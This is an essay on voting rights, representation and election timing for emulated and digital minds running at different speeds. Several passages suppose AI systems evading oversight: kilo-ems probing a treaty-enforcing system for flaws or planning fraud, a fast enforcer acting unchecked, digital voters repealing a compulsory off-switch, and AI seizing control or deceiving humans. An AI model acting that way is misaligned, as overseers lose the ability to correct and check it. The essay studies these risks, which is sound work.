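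Neither reply works for emulations, because they have an obvious default, the mind of the person scanned, and that person's other wishes come with it. Adding loyalty to an emulation would mean altering an existing person's political views. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, a company finds that its emulation, Emma, has begun to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, and deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing and argue that consent obtained this way is morally objectionable. Bostrom and Shulman likewise accept that informed consent does not reliably protect a mind when somebody has engineered the consent.

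A less troubling option for emulations would be to scan only people who already support the settlement, or to license only those people for copying. This would not alter anyone's mind, but the government would be choosing its voters by their opinions.

Designing minds to vote for human protection also conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's own warning about mass-produced minds that reliably support a cause. Human protection may be a good cause, but other factions will think the same of theirs. The most defensible version is to design minds that support only a short list of protections and are free to disagree about everything else.

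Critics of the later paper say that it relies too much on comparisons with humans and animals, when designers can choose what AI systems want. This objection is strong for an AI built from scratch, whose makers might be able to prevent the conflict, but weaker for emulations, which would start out with human ambitions and have to be bargained with.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Bostrom and Shulman's other way of keeping the bargain is a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce an agreement permanently. Software can be copied exactly, so the bot's loyalties need not change over time. They think it would often need at least human-level general intelligence.

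Two parties that distrust each other could build the enforcement system together, so that both understood how it worked. This fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the system and the more capable party could inspect it, which fails if the less capable party can't design a good enough one. Humans would probably be the less capable party in a bargain with kilo-ems, who could spend 1,000 subjective years per calendar year looking for weaknesses. The second method is therefore safer for humans, provided they design the system before they fall too far behind.

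Differences in speed also make it hard for an enforcer to be both effective and supervised by humans. An enforcer running at *s* = 1 could easily miss a fraud that kilo-ems planned and finished in an hour, which would be about six subjective weeks for them. An enforcer running at *s* = 1,000 could keep up, but between one human working day and the next it would make decisions for almost two subjective years without any human checking them.

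Permanence is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could be used to enforce either minority rights or tyranny, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could persist even if both parties came to regret them. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many permanent choices early, which is in tension with their demand for ultra-stable protections. A reasonable middle course would be to make only the basic guarantees permanent, such as the human share of resources and the veto, and let everything else change.

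### Withholding the vote

Another way to protect humans is to refuse digital minds the vote, at least for now. Some US states go further and rule out legal personhood for AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and a similar bill that Oklahoma's House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022, including one in Wisconsin that would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal right.

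A more moderate proposal would grant digital minds economic rights but not political ones. The LessWrong post *personhood for digital minds is good* supports giving them a status like a company's, with legal rights and the ability to lobby politicians but no vote. The reason for withholding the vote is that nobody yet has the tools to solve the copying problem. But this would still allow lobbying, where speed helps most.

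MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that digital beings with moral standing should have political representation, though they too worry about copied voters. They think giving AI systems more freedoms could make a takeover easier, because the systems would start with more power. But it could also give the systems less reason to deceive humans or seize control, since they could pursue their goals openly. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, but warn against pushing for as many rights as possible.

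Votes are riskier than these other rights because voters can change the rules. Alexander and Simon argue that even AI systems with fundamental rights could be subject to a compulsory off-switch. Suspending a system while preserving its stored state would restrict its liberty without ending its existence, and courts already allow restrictions on liberty, such as quarantine, if the government follows fair procedures. This is a good reply to people who oppose all AI rights on safety grounds, but it does not settle whether AI systems should vote, because a majority of digital voters could repeal the off-switch law.

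Uncertainty about consciousness is another reason for caution. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that are 15% likely to be persons, and warns that treating them as full equals would give probable non-persons a path to citizenship and the vote. One alternative is to weight rights by probability. If votes were weighted this way, a million such systems would have 150,000 votes between them. But the argument from uncertainty doesn't apply to emulations that society already accepts as conscious.

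The case against withholding votes is that it creates a permanent class of workers with no say. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine AI systems that follow fair rules and help produce society's wealth, but humans tell them that "you may put in but you cannot take out". Their argument concerns a fair share of goods for AI systems that may not be sentient, but the complaint is at least as strong when an emulated person pays taxes and cannot vote. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel argues similarly that a duplicated AI person would not be fully equal to the original without a vote.

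Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions that public safety requires, and that society could pay it after the danger has passed if it preserves their stored states. Society could compensate for lost votes in the same way, although money is a poor substitute for a say in the laws. A temporary ban should end when a condition is met, such as the development of a reliable way to count persons, rather than on a fixed date, because a delay that seems short to a human legislator would last millennia for a kilo-em.

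## Does subjective time measure a voter's stake?

Ten calendar years without a vote would last 10,000 subjective years for a kilo-em, which sounds like a far greater loss than a human would suffer. Speed-weighted voting relies on that impression, but its supporters have to establish two independent claims: that people who live through more subjective time have more at stake in political decisions, and that people with more at stake should get more votes.

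### Fast minds in prison and in pain

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish subjective time from a mistaken sense of time. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer to a human, but it probably has little effect on how fast the brain performs basic computations, whereas a fast emulation does compute faster.

They then imagine a court that sentences an emulation to four years in prison. If the court means calendar years, a kilo-em serves 4,000 subjective years. If it means subjective years, the kilo-em is free in about 35 hours. They also imagine a fast AI and a human who are both in pain. Relieving the AI might be more urgent, because it suffers more during each second of delay. If a doctor took an hour to arrive, a patient at *s* = 1,000 would wait six subjective weeks.

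Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" the principle that wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. Shulman and Bostrom cite this principle to support measuring longer lives by subjective time and give no further argument. Both papers depend on how natural the examples feel.

In a forum thread begun by Tomasik (2011), *Sentience and clock speed*, Pablo Stafforini argued that the same program contains the same quantity of pain at any speed, and that a faster computer only makes the pain denser. Tomasik agreed that if happiness takes 20 steps of computation, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them. A kilo-em runs a thousand times as many steps in a calendar year as a human-speed emulation, so on this view it can gain or lose a thousand times as much in that year. However, a headache lasting two subjective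 hours is equally bad at every speed. The kilo-em suffers more only when something outside its mind, such as the doctor's journey, determines how long the pain lasts in calendar time.

### Mogensen's doubts about felt duration

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that nobody has explained why subjective duration should matter. If a pain lasts six minutes but the sufferer always believes it lasted five, the mistake doesn't make the pain any less bad. So if subjective duration matters, it must be a feature of the experience itself, not a belief about it. Mogensen looks for a theory of what that feature could be.

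According to one theory, time feels slow when people notice their thoughts racing compared with the events around them. This fits reports from accidents, such as one from a student who felt that five minutes had passed when the car had stopped within seconds. But a pain doesn't seem worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move quickly relative to outside events. The theory also has an odd implication for emulations, because a kilo-em in a virtual world that ran at its own speed would notice no mismatch, so its days would feel no longer than a human's.

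Another theory treats experience as a series of frames, like a film, and equates felt duration with the number of frames. There is some evidence for this, since people watching a spinning disc under steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. But Mogensen points out that a mind could have continuous experience, without frames. If its unbroken pain counted as a single frame, eight hours of agony would be no worse than one second. So the number of frames can't simply be the measure of how bad a pain is, and we still need an explanation of why that number matters.

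Mogensen considers two explanations. Faster frames might capture brief peaks of pain that slower ones would average out, but a steady pain has no peaks. Alternatively, pain might come in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, and time might feel slower when the bursts come closer together. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, closing the gaps entirely makes the pain worse by a factor of at most

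*1 + y/x*

If the gaps between bursts of human consciousness were as long as the bursts, a fast mind's pain could be at most twice as bad as a human's. A factor of 1,000 would require people to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Even a factor of two may be too high for emulations, because faster hardware would presumably shorten the bursts along with the gaps. This explanation also still measures pain by the clock, because the pain is worse only in that it fills more clock time.

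Many people find subjective time convincing as a measure of a voter's stake because of a thought experiment that Mogensen sets out. Probes record all the neural activity of a woman, Simone. After her death, one computer uses the recordings to simulate her life in less than an hour, and another does so over decades. If simulations can be conscious, each has the same experiences as Simone, and none can tell how fast it is running. It seems to follow that all these lives feel equally good and that clock time can't matter.

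Mogensen replies that experiences can match at every moment and still differ in value. Suppose two minds with almost no memory feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. If each moment *t* of the shorter pain is paired with moment *2t* of the longer one, neither mind could tell the paired moments apart. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse. A critic could answer that Simone's simulations all perform the same computation. Mogensen responds that standard models of computation leave time out, so they can't show that time makes no difference to a conscious mind.

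The example of the two pains refutes the idea that indistinguishable pains are always equally bad, but it doesn't show that slowing a mind down makes its pain worse. On the same computer, the longer pain would take twice as many steps, so somebody who counts steps, as Stafforini and Tomasik do, can agree that it is worse. Simone's fast and slow simulations, however, take the same number of steps. Mogensen offers the paper as a challenge to defenders of felt duration and admits to having no proof that they are wrong.

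Measuring stakes by clock time also has awkward results. One subjective minute of toothache would count as almost 17 hours of pain for a milli-em. Speeding up a sufferer would count as relief, even if the sufferer felt exactly the same pain. A citizen could also use slow copies to multiply their stake as cheaply as they could multiply their votes under equal voting, because each copy's feelings would fill as much clock time as the original's.

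The answer could even depend on how the computer's calculations are timed. A milli-em's computer might calculate each step in a ten-thousandth of a second and then sit idle until the next tenth of a second. If the milli-em is unconscious while the computer is idle, it is in pain for only a thousandth of the clock time, as the subjective measure implies, but if its experience persists until the next step, it is in pain the whole time.

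### What a fast citizen can lose besides comfort

Mogensen's argument is about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but votes also protect many other interests. A law that bars a kilo-em from its profession for one calendar year takes away up to a thousand subjective years of work, along with the projects and achievements that would have filled them. Those projects would be lost even if clock time is the best measure of pain. This loss is the most secure reason to think that fast citizens often have more at stake.

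Subjective time rarely justifies giving a kilo-em a thousand times a human's voting weight, because nobody can lose more life than they have left. A kilo-em with 200 subjective years of work ahead has five times as much to lose as a human with 40, though it would lose those years sooner in calendar time.

Asking emulations would not settle how much subjective duration matters for feelings, because an emulation that ran through the same day at two speeds would describe both days in identical words. Neuroscientists might discover whether experience comes in bursts and how long the gaps are, which would test one of the explanations above. Answering the rest of the question requires a theory of felt duration that also explains why it matters, and nobody has one yet.

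### Three policies and three speeds

Stakes also depend on the policy. The table gives illustrative figures for how much subjective time each citizen would lose under different policies. One unit of money is again the cost of running a mind at *s* = 1 for a year.

| Policy or event | Emulation at *s* = 1 | Kilo-em | Milli-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for four calendar years | 4 years | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
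| Prison for four subjective years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Yearly hardware charge of 1% of running costs | 3.7 days a year | 10 years a year | 5 minutes a year |
| Yearly hardware charge of 0.01 units per emulation | 3.7 days a year | 3.7 days a year | Everything |
| Deadly flood tonight, with 50 subjective years left to live | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |

A voter's stake is proportional to speed for the calendar sentence and the percentage charge. Under the fixed charge, the kilo-em and the human-speed emulation lose about the same amount of subjective time, because a unit of money buys about as much of it at either speed. The milli-em spends only 0.001 units a year, so a charge ten times as large would bankrupt it. Speed-weighted voting would give it only a thousandth of a vote on such a charge, even though its survival would be at stake.

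A flood barrier that saves everybody once, tonight, is worth whatever life each person has left, regardless of their speed. If floods come at random about once a century, slower people have more to gain from the barrier. During 50 subjective years, a human has a 39% chance of meeting a flood and a kilo-em has about one chance in 2,000, while a milli-em would meet about 500 floods. Emulations might reduce their losses by storing copies of themselves elsewhere, which biological humans can't do.

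Legislators can also change the stakes by redrafting the law. Setting prison sentences in subjective years moves prison from the first row of the table to the second. This has drawbacks. Under a four-year sentence, the victims of a kilo-em fraudster would see it released after 35 hours, while a milli-em would be imprisoned for 4,000 calendar years. But the more carefully legislators choose their units, the less a citizen's speed predicts that citizen's stake.

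A general election bundles all these policies together. If only 1% of what a government does affected people in proportion to their speed, and the rest affected everybody equally, a kilo-em's total stake would still be about 11 times a human's. At 10%, it would be about 101 times. Stakes would therefore still be unequal, but *s* itself would be far too large a weight. A formula built this way would also give every mind nearly one vote even if it ran very slowly, which would again reward making slow copies.

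### Votes for the years ahead

Young and old voters in today's democracies already have different amounts of time at stake. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs 1998) begins with a 1970 magazine article whose author wanted everybody to lose the vote at retirement or at 70. Van Parijs worried that ageing electorates would run down natural resources and overload pension systems. In Belgium the median elector was about 41 in 1980, and forecasters expected the median to reach 56 by 2050.

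Among several remedies, Van Parijs considers making votes proportional to remaining life expectancy, as if each voter held a proxy for their own future selves. A simple version gives one extra vote for every 25 years a person can expect to live. Based on American life expectancy in 1994, citizens would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

When voters run at different speeds, this rule gives opposite answers depending on whether it counts subjective or calendar years. A human with 50 years left, a kilo-em with 200 subjective years left and a milli-em with 80 would have three, nine and four votes respectively if it counted subjective years, but three, one and 3,201 if it counted calendar years. If the aim is to make voters care about the distant calendar future, as it is for Van Parijs, the rule should count calendar years and slow voters should dominate.

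Van Parijs also found that weighting votes by life expectancy discriminates between groups. Women would have more votes than men at some ages. Black American men would never have three votes, because their remaining life expectancy dropped below 50 years before they reached voting age. Van Parijs calls this unacceptable, since unequal conditions can't justify giving their victims less power. He prefers weights based on age alone, as a stand-in for how long people would live without those inequalities.

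Weighting votes by speed is open to the same objection, because it gives less weight to the votes of emulations too poor to run fast. The same fix, weighting everyone by the speed they would have with equal budgets, would leave few differences between voters' weights.

Van Parijs defends age weights only by their results. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, defends them by voters' stakes. Angell accepts Christiano's idea that citizens of a modern state share a common world in which their interests are deeply entangled, but points out that this makes their stakes equal only if they all live under the new parliament's laws for equally long. Some voters die during the term. Laws are also hard to reverse, as with Britain's exit from the European Union, so each election affects more future years for the young than for the old. Angell therefore treats the time a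 voter will live under the laws as a rough measure of stakes, and concludes that votes should count for less as voters age.

Angell makes a parallel argument from coercion. If the vote helps to justify a state's power to bind people, then people bound for longer have a stronger claim to it. This argument doesn't depend on how anything feels, so Mogensen's doubts don't apply. A kilo-em makes 4,000 years of choices under one parliament's laws. However, Angell wrote about ordinary humans and never had to say whether exposure to the law should be measured in calendar time or in the voter's own time.

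Angell answers the objection that age weights make citizens unequal by arguing that such weights can give everyone equal power over a whole life, if each person receives the same lifetime total of votes and uses more of them when young. Applied to emulations, this would give fast citizens some extra weight without relying on any claim about subjective time. Suppose each citizen has 100 votes for life. A human who lives through 15 elections would cast about seven votes at each, a kilo-em who lived through only one would cast all 100 at once, and a milli-em who lived through 20,000 would cast 0.005 at each. The kilo-em would have 15 times the human's weight, not 1,000 times. But every new copy would add another 100 votes, unless it had to share its maker's votes.

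### Accepting the stakes and refusing the votes

Supporters of equal voting can admit that kilo-ems have more at stake only if their reasons don't depend on equal stakes. Angell quotes Poama and Volacu, who argue that even allocating votes by stake favours equal votes, because most elections affect everybody's interests about equally on average. That reason would no longer hold if citizens lived at very different speeds. Kolodny's defence of equal voting on grounds of social equality would still hold, because it concerns rank, not stakes.

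Angell answers that unequal power isn't demeaning when the reason for it treats everyone with equal respect. This argument is more convincing for age than for speed, because everyone who is old was once young and had the larger vote, while a biological human would have one vote for life against the thousand held by an emulation running a thousand times faster.

Erman, whom Angell also quotes, raises a harder challenge. If people with no stake in a decision get no vote, giving a full vote to someone with hardly any stake seems arbitrary. A supporter of equal voting can reply that citizenship doesn't come in degrees. On this view, a milli-em is a member because it must obey the law for as long as it exists, even if that time feels like only a few hours.

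This reply does not address the kilo-em's larger stake, so its supporters need other ways to protect people with a lot to lose. Angell suggests one in a note about friends choosing a takeaway: if one of them is severely allergic to Italian food, a right to veto it may be more fitting than extra votes. Similarly, a constitution could forbid any prison sentence longer than a subjective lifetime. If fast emulations had only 0.1% of the votes, this ban would protect them far better than a few extra votes would.

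Whether votes should follow stakes would be settled by judging cases, and one that doesn't involve emulations is a citizen who will die three months after a general election. If votes should follow exposure to the laws of the new four-year parliament, this citizen should have about a sixteenth of a vote, or even less if the laws' lasting effects count. Angell accepts that the principle reduces the votes of the terminally ill. Anyone who thinks this is wrong in itself, and not merely cruel or impractical, has already rejected the claim that votes should follow stakes, whatever philosophers conclude about subjective time.

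## How often a mixed-speed society can vote and decide

Whether or not people with more at stake should get more votes, a state has to set voting dates. Any period set by the calendar lasts a million times longer in subjective time for a kilo-em than for a milli-em.

| Procedure | Biological human | Kilo-em | Milli-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting of parliament | 8 hours | 333 days | 29 seconds |
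| Polling day of 24 hours | 1 day | 2.7 years | 86 seconds |
| Time to object to a new law | 30 days | 82 years | 43 minutes |
| Public consultation | 90 days | 246 years | 2.2 hours |

Setting the calendar to suit the fastest citizens would make elections too frequent for everyone else. If kilo-ems voted every four subjective years, elections would come every 35 calendar hours, or about 250 times a year. A biological human who spent one hour thinking about each would spend more than six working weeks a year on them, and a milli-em would face a new election every two subjective minutes. A 90-day consultation would run through about 60 elections, so a government's term would end long before all the replies arrived.

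A compromise interval also works badly. Measured against four-year terms, an interval of 46 days would be 32 times too short for humans, who would vote eight times a year, and 32 times too long for kilo-ems, who would wait 126 subjective years between votes. If the range also includes milli-ems, the compromise is four calendar years again, because kilo-ems run 1,000 times faster than humans and milli-ems run 1,000 times slower.

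European human rights law has a test for whether the interval between elections is reasonable. In *Timke v. Germany* (1995), a German citizen complained that the state of Lower Saxony had lengthened its parliament's term from four years to five. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the court, unanimously rejected the case. It reasoned that elections exist so that fundamental changes in public opinion reach parliament. If elections are too close together, governments can't plan or carry out what voters want, and if they are too far apart, the parties in parliament may stop resembling the electorate.

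If kilo-ems and humans share one parliament, a single election interval can fail both halves of this test. A term of four calendar years is long enough to build a power station, but few kilo-ems would still be working by the end of it. A 35-hour term might keep up with kilo-em opinion but would make it impossible to plan anything physical.

Frequent elections also discourage people from voting. In *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, Kostelka (2025) asked 12,221 people in five European countries about a fictional regular voter who skipped a parliamentary election because he was busy at work. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the acceptability of his absence 4.48 if it was the only election that year and 4.89 if he had already voted in three others. People who saw voting as a duty judged him more harshly overall, but the extra elections softened their judgement as much as other people's.

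The change in attitudes is small, but frequent elections may also lower turnout. LSE's *Holding frequent national elections may lead to lower turnout in European Parliament* (2021) reports that the chance of a voter with little interest in politics taking part fell from 79.9% to 63% as the number of other elections rose from none to seven. Among highly interested voters, it fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Nobody has studied 250 elections a year, but the effect would presumably be much larger.

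If elections followed the kilo-ems' calendar, only slower citizens would tire of voting, since kilo-ems would still vote once every four years of their own time. In the example electorate under speed-weighted voting, biological humans and fast emulations each have half the votes. If human turnout fell from 79.9% to 63% and the fast emulations' turnout stayed at 79.9%, the calendar would give the fast group a majority, with 56% of the votes cast.

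### A right to real-time interaction

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered these barriers as a question of rights. Sandberg observes that human rights typically depend on dealing with other people and with institutions, which an emulation at a very different speed can't do. A slow one misses social life because it goes by too quickly, while a very fast one faces signal delays and the "glacial slowness" of biological humans. Sandberg concludes that emulated people need access to real-time interaction if they are to enjoy human rights. They also need contact with the world outside their simulation, because events there affect them and they can't be equal citizens without that contact.

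George Dvorsky reported on a talk by Sandberg in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* He wanted to add "time-rate rights" to a list that already included the right not to be shut down and the right to copy oneself.

Hanson replied to Sandberg in the Overcoming Bias post *Random Rights Are Bad* that rights limit people's options. A law requiring every meal to come with a waiter, a tablecloth and unlimited drinks would close the food trucks and leave diners with expensive restaurants. Hanson argues that requiring every emulation to live in real time would likewise make life a thousand times more expensive for those that run at a thousandth of human speed, so far fewer of them would exist. He adds that Sandberg's reasoning would also justify forbidding people to live in remote places or to refuse a smartphone.

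This is a strong argument against a compulsory minimum speed, but Sandberg asked for access to a minimum speed, not a requirement to run at it. A reader commented under Hanson's post that diners don't have to accept free drinks. Emulations could likewise waive the right and live as slowly as they liked. Employers could make the waiver a formality by copying only people who had already signed it. Hanson would probably see nothing wrong with that, since the copies would remember choosing it.

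Another reader took Hanson to be defending fast, rich emulations against the charge that they shut out poor ones. On this reading, nobody may stop the rich from running fast, just as nobody may stop them from living on a private island. But a state that allows private islands can still refuse to hold its parliament on one. The comparison therefore suggests that public institutions would have to hold hearings, debates and ballots at a speed that citizens could join, while private life could run at any speed.

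The cost depends on how much real time the right includes. Running each of the example's ten thousand retirees at human speed for 40 hours before an election would cost the state 46 units per term, where one unit is the cost of running a mind at *s* = 1 for a year. By comparison, fast emulations spend four million units on running themselves. Running the retirees at human speed permanently would cost 10,000 units a year. The example country could afford that, but every slow copy anyone made would then qualify for a subsidy worth a thousand times its own running costs.

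A retiree who attended all 40 hours would also spend more than half of its subjective time during the term on politics, since the rest of the term lasts only 35 subjective hours.

### Slow parliaments and fast ministers

Legislatures exist partly to decide slowly. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that constitutions were designed for legislatures and courts to deliberate and for the executive to act quickly. As economic and social life speeds up, the executive gains an advantage that the designers never intended. His essay *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* describes the result as a decline of parliaments almost everywhere in the rich liberal world, with executives and administrators gaining large, poorly defined powers to make law.

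Scheuerman was writing about human societies, in which ministers and legislators think at the same speed. The executive is quicker because fewer people have to agree. Emulations would add a much larger advantage, since a kilo-em minister could think a thousand times faster than the legislators. If a member of parliament asked a question at nine in the morning and the vote was at five, the minister would have 333 subjective days to prepare, enough to rewrite the bill and model every objection.

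Saward (2015) thinks in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* that writers on acceleration exaggerate how helpless democracies are. States can often regulate fast-moving things within their borders, such as private investment, but often fail to manage slow ones, such as ageing populations and global warming. Politicians also manage how fast they appear to be. For example, a mayor can promise urgent action in public while consulting carefully in private.

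Regulation should also work for emulations, because their minds run on physical machines that a state could inspect, tax or limit. But a kilo-em minister could appear to be taking time over a decision after a subjective year of private planning, and human voters would have no way to know about the planning.

Speed would also affect which citizens could follow politics. Saward quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's worry that poor people slow down while others accelerate, leaving "a mosaic of temporal ghettos". The phrase is largely a metaphor for today's humans, but emulations who ran out of money would literally slow down. A debate that felt like a month to the rich could end before the slower emulations heard of it.

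Another danger is that government starts to swing back and forth. The model in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) compares democracy to just-in-time manufacturing, with parliament and government reacting to changes in what voters want. These reactions take time. For example, when Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the plan at the time allowed three or more years to carry out the decision. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts show that cultural processes are accelerating* (2019) concludes that democracies become unstable once public opinion forms faster than the political system responds.

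Suppose that kilo-ems, who live 1,000 times faster than humans, demand more data centres and parliament takes four months to pass a law. By then, they have lived more than 300 subjective years and perhaps want the land for something else. Parliament reverses the law, and four months later the reversal is out of date as well. Kilo-ems would take about nine hours to form an opinion that takes humans a year, so a mixed society would be far past any threshold at which slow lawmaking makes policy swing back and forth.

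How much this matters depends on the voting rule. Under equal voting, the fast emulations in the example are too few for their changes of mind to shift parliament often, but under speed-weighted voting the model would predict serious trouble. Applying the model to politics is speculative, though, because the evidence in the 2019 paper comes from how quickly songs move through the charts.

### Votes that citizens can change at any time

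A mixed-speed society could shorten the delay by replacing election day with continuous voting. Each citizen's vote would stay in force until they changed it, and a government would fall when it lost its majority. This version is a sketch and does not come from the literature on emulations.

Continuous voting has an important advantage for slow citizens, because their votes would still count while they slept or took no interest. A milli-em could vote once and be represented for years, without needing to catch a polling day that lasted 86 subjective seconds. Kilo-ems would no longer have to wait four subjective millennia between elections.

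But fast citizens would decide when the government changed. Suppose the government leads by 800 votes among the example's 1,010,000 other citizens. The thousand fast emulations could bring it down by voting together. If they all changed their minds every subjective year, the country would change government nearly three times a day, even if no one else changed their vote.

The obvious fix is to make it harder to change governments. If an opposition needed a lead of two percentage points, fast emulations couldn't change the government by themselves under equal voting, but they easily could under speed-weighted voting. Requiring the opposition to stay ahead for 30 calendar days would work under both, but kilo-ems would then wait 82 subjective years for a change of government, which is much better than 4,000 years but still a lifetime.

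Continuous voting would still burden human voters, because they could never stop paying attention. Today's campaigns concentrate political argument into a few weeks, and most people can ignore politics for the rest of the term. A kilo-em party could run a subjective year of campaigning every nine hours. The election office would also need to know which ballot belonged to whom so that citizens could change their votes, which would make it harder to keep ballots secret.

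### Different clocks for different laws

With separate governments, each speed group could keep its own calendar for its own affairs. For shared matters, a common parliament could set the timetable for each kind of law according to how hard a mistake would be to undo.

Parliament could enact easily reversible rules, such as a limit on advertising to fast emulations, before a public vote. Each rule would take effect at once and lapse after 60 calendar days unless voters confirmed it. Kilo-ems would get quick protection against a new fraud, but slower citizens would live with a rule they had not yet approved. Even this short trial would last 164 subjective years for a kilo-em, which is most of a working career.

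Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as turning farmland into data centres or deleting stored minds, should take effect only after citizens have had time to object. Saward lists several tools that build delay into democracy, including committee scrutiny, pauses for public comment, pilot projects and multi-stage referendums, in which people vote, think again and vote a second time. With six months between the votes, kilo-ems would have 500 subjective years to reconsider, and most of those who voted the first time would have retired before the second ballot.

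Delay mainly harms fast citizens. A 30-day wait is a minor nuisance for a human, but for a kilo-em it means 82 years of living with the problem the law was meant to fix. Delay also favours whoever benefits from the existing law. As with long campaigns, a pause designed to let humans think would give kilo-ems far more time to lobby them.

A delay alone cannot protect the slowest citizens. To give a milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, 30 subjective days to consider a bill, parliament would have to wait 82 calendar years. A better rule would be to alert slow citizens when a bill affects them and pay for them to speed up for long enough to read it and respond.

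The number of rules to vote on could make any of these schemes unworkable. If fast legislators passed one shared rule every subjective month, they would pass 12,000 a year, and each 60-day confirmation ballot would contain about 2,000 of them, more than any human could read. The state would have to put only challenged rules to a vote, perhaps when a fixed number of citizens signed an objection. Someone with enough slow copies could collect those signatures at little expense, so the petition would need the same protections against copying as an election.

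### Meeting at one speed

Speed matching means temporarily running citizens at the same speed so they can deliberate or vote together. In the Overcoming Bias post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that emulations with very different speeds could talk naturally if the slower one temporarily moved to faster hardware.

Emulations can debate at a common speed for little extra cost, because a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. If a milli-em and a kilo-em held a 40-hour debate at *s* = 1,000, it would take 2.4 calendar minutes and cost the milli-em no more than a 40-hour debate at human speed. But biological humans can't speed up, so if one joins the debate, the common speed has to be *s* = 1 and the fast emulations have to slow down.

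A kilo-em that slows down for one calendar day misses about 2.7 subjective years of what its faster colleagues are doing. It still has as many subjective years ahead of it as before, but it falls behind its colleagues, much as somebody does who takes a long leave from work. If every fast emulation in the country slowed down on the same day, as if for a public holiday, none would fall behind the others, and the country would lose one day of the fast economy's output, or just under 0.3% of a year's.

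Foreign kilo-ems would keep working during the holiday, however, so each vote would give rivals of the country's defence staff and exporters a lead of nearly three subjective years. The holiday would therefore probably need a treaty or exemptions. Citizens would also be tempted to cheat, since one hidden copy kept at full speed could give them years of strategic advice during a single day of debate. Preventing this would require the same intrusive monitoring as speed-weighted voting, although only for one day.

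People who meet at the same speed can still be unequal, because a kilo-em, an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human, could arrive after centuries of subjective preparation. Hanson expects subordinates to speed up to their boss's pace for meetings and to let the boss inspect their emotions through their hardware, while the boss's feelings stay hidden. He thinks that when speeds differ, slower emulations would generally be more transparent. A public assembly would therefore need to ban such inspections and give slower members time and help to prepare.

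With those rules, speed matching seems the best remedy for large, infrequent decisions, because it is the only one that lets all citizens argue with each other. It does not help with the thousands of small decisions in between.

### What happened when stock exchanges slowed fast traders

Some financial markets already have rules that slow down fast participants. If a trader offers to sell a stock at one price and the price then rises elsewhere, a fast trader can buy at the old price before the seller updates the offer. Economists call the seller's loss adverse selection. The Investors Exchange (IEX), a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond, which gives its computers time to update certain orders to the new price before the fast trader's order arrives.

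When IEX became a national exchange, it introduced stocks in alphabetical order. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, compared stocks that had already switched with those that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks already heavily traded on IEX. Adverse selection also fell. Prices incorporated new information better on average, but for the stocks most traded on IEX, past price movements became more useful for predicting later ones, which suggests slower adjustment. Because the access delay and exchange status took effect together, the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

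*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* provides similar evidence from Betfair, a betting exchange that had for over a decade imposed a delay between placing and processing a bet. When Betfair lengthened the delay, customers placed more orders and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

Delays can also backfire. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) examines a Canadian exchange that imposed a random delay but exempted certain orders. Fast traders who could use the exemption watched other exchanges and withdrew their offers before slower orders arrived. Their profits rose at the expense of other traders and the market as a whole. According to research reviewed in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), random delays can also encourage traders to invest in more speed, and an exchange that processes orders in frequent batches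 works better than one that trades continuously.

The Canadian case suggests that exemptions would be risky in a mixed-speed society. If ministers could skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, a fast executive would have the same advantage as those traders. The finding on batches mildly supports counting changeable votes at fixed times, perhaps once a month, instead of letting governments fall at any moment.

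A more basic limit of the comparison is that the delay at IEX worked for slow traders because equally fast software was acting for them. Nobody there reads the news and changes an order within 350 microseconds, so the delay only has to be long enough for a computer. A 30-day wait before a law takes effect relies on human beings to notice the law, understand it and object, while fast citizens have a thousand times as long to prepare. Success is also easier to measure in markets, since traders want better prices and researchers can measure those, whereas citizens disagree about what a good law is.

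### What would show that one calendar is enough

The test from *Timke* depends on how fast public opinion changes, so it would be most useful to know how quickly fast citizens change their minds about matters they share with slow ones. Their opinions might follow events. A new power station takes years to build no matter how fast citizens think, and there may be little new to learn about it until it opens. If kilo-ems' views on energy, land and defence changed mainly in response to such events, an election every few calendar years might represent them tolerably well, however long the wait felt.

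Alternatively, opinions might change mainly because people argue, age and are replaced by others. Kilo-ems with careers of about 73 calendar days would go through about 20 working generations in a four-year term. Even if no individual ever changed their mind, the electorate would be made up of different people by the next election. Early emulation societies could find out which account is right by polling fast citizens on the same shared questions every few calendar days.

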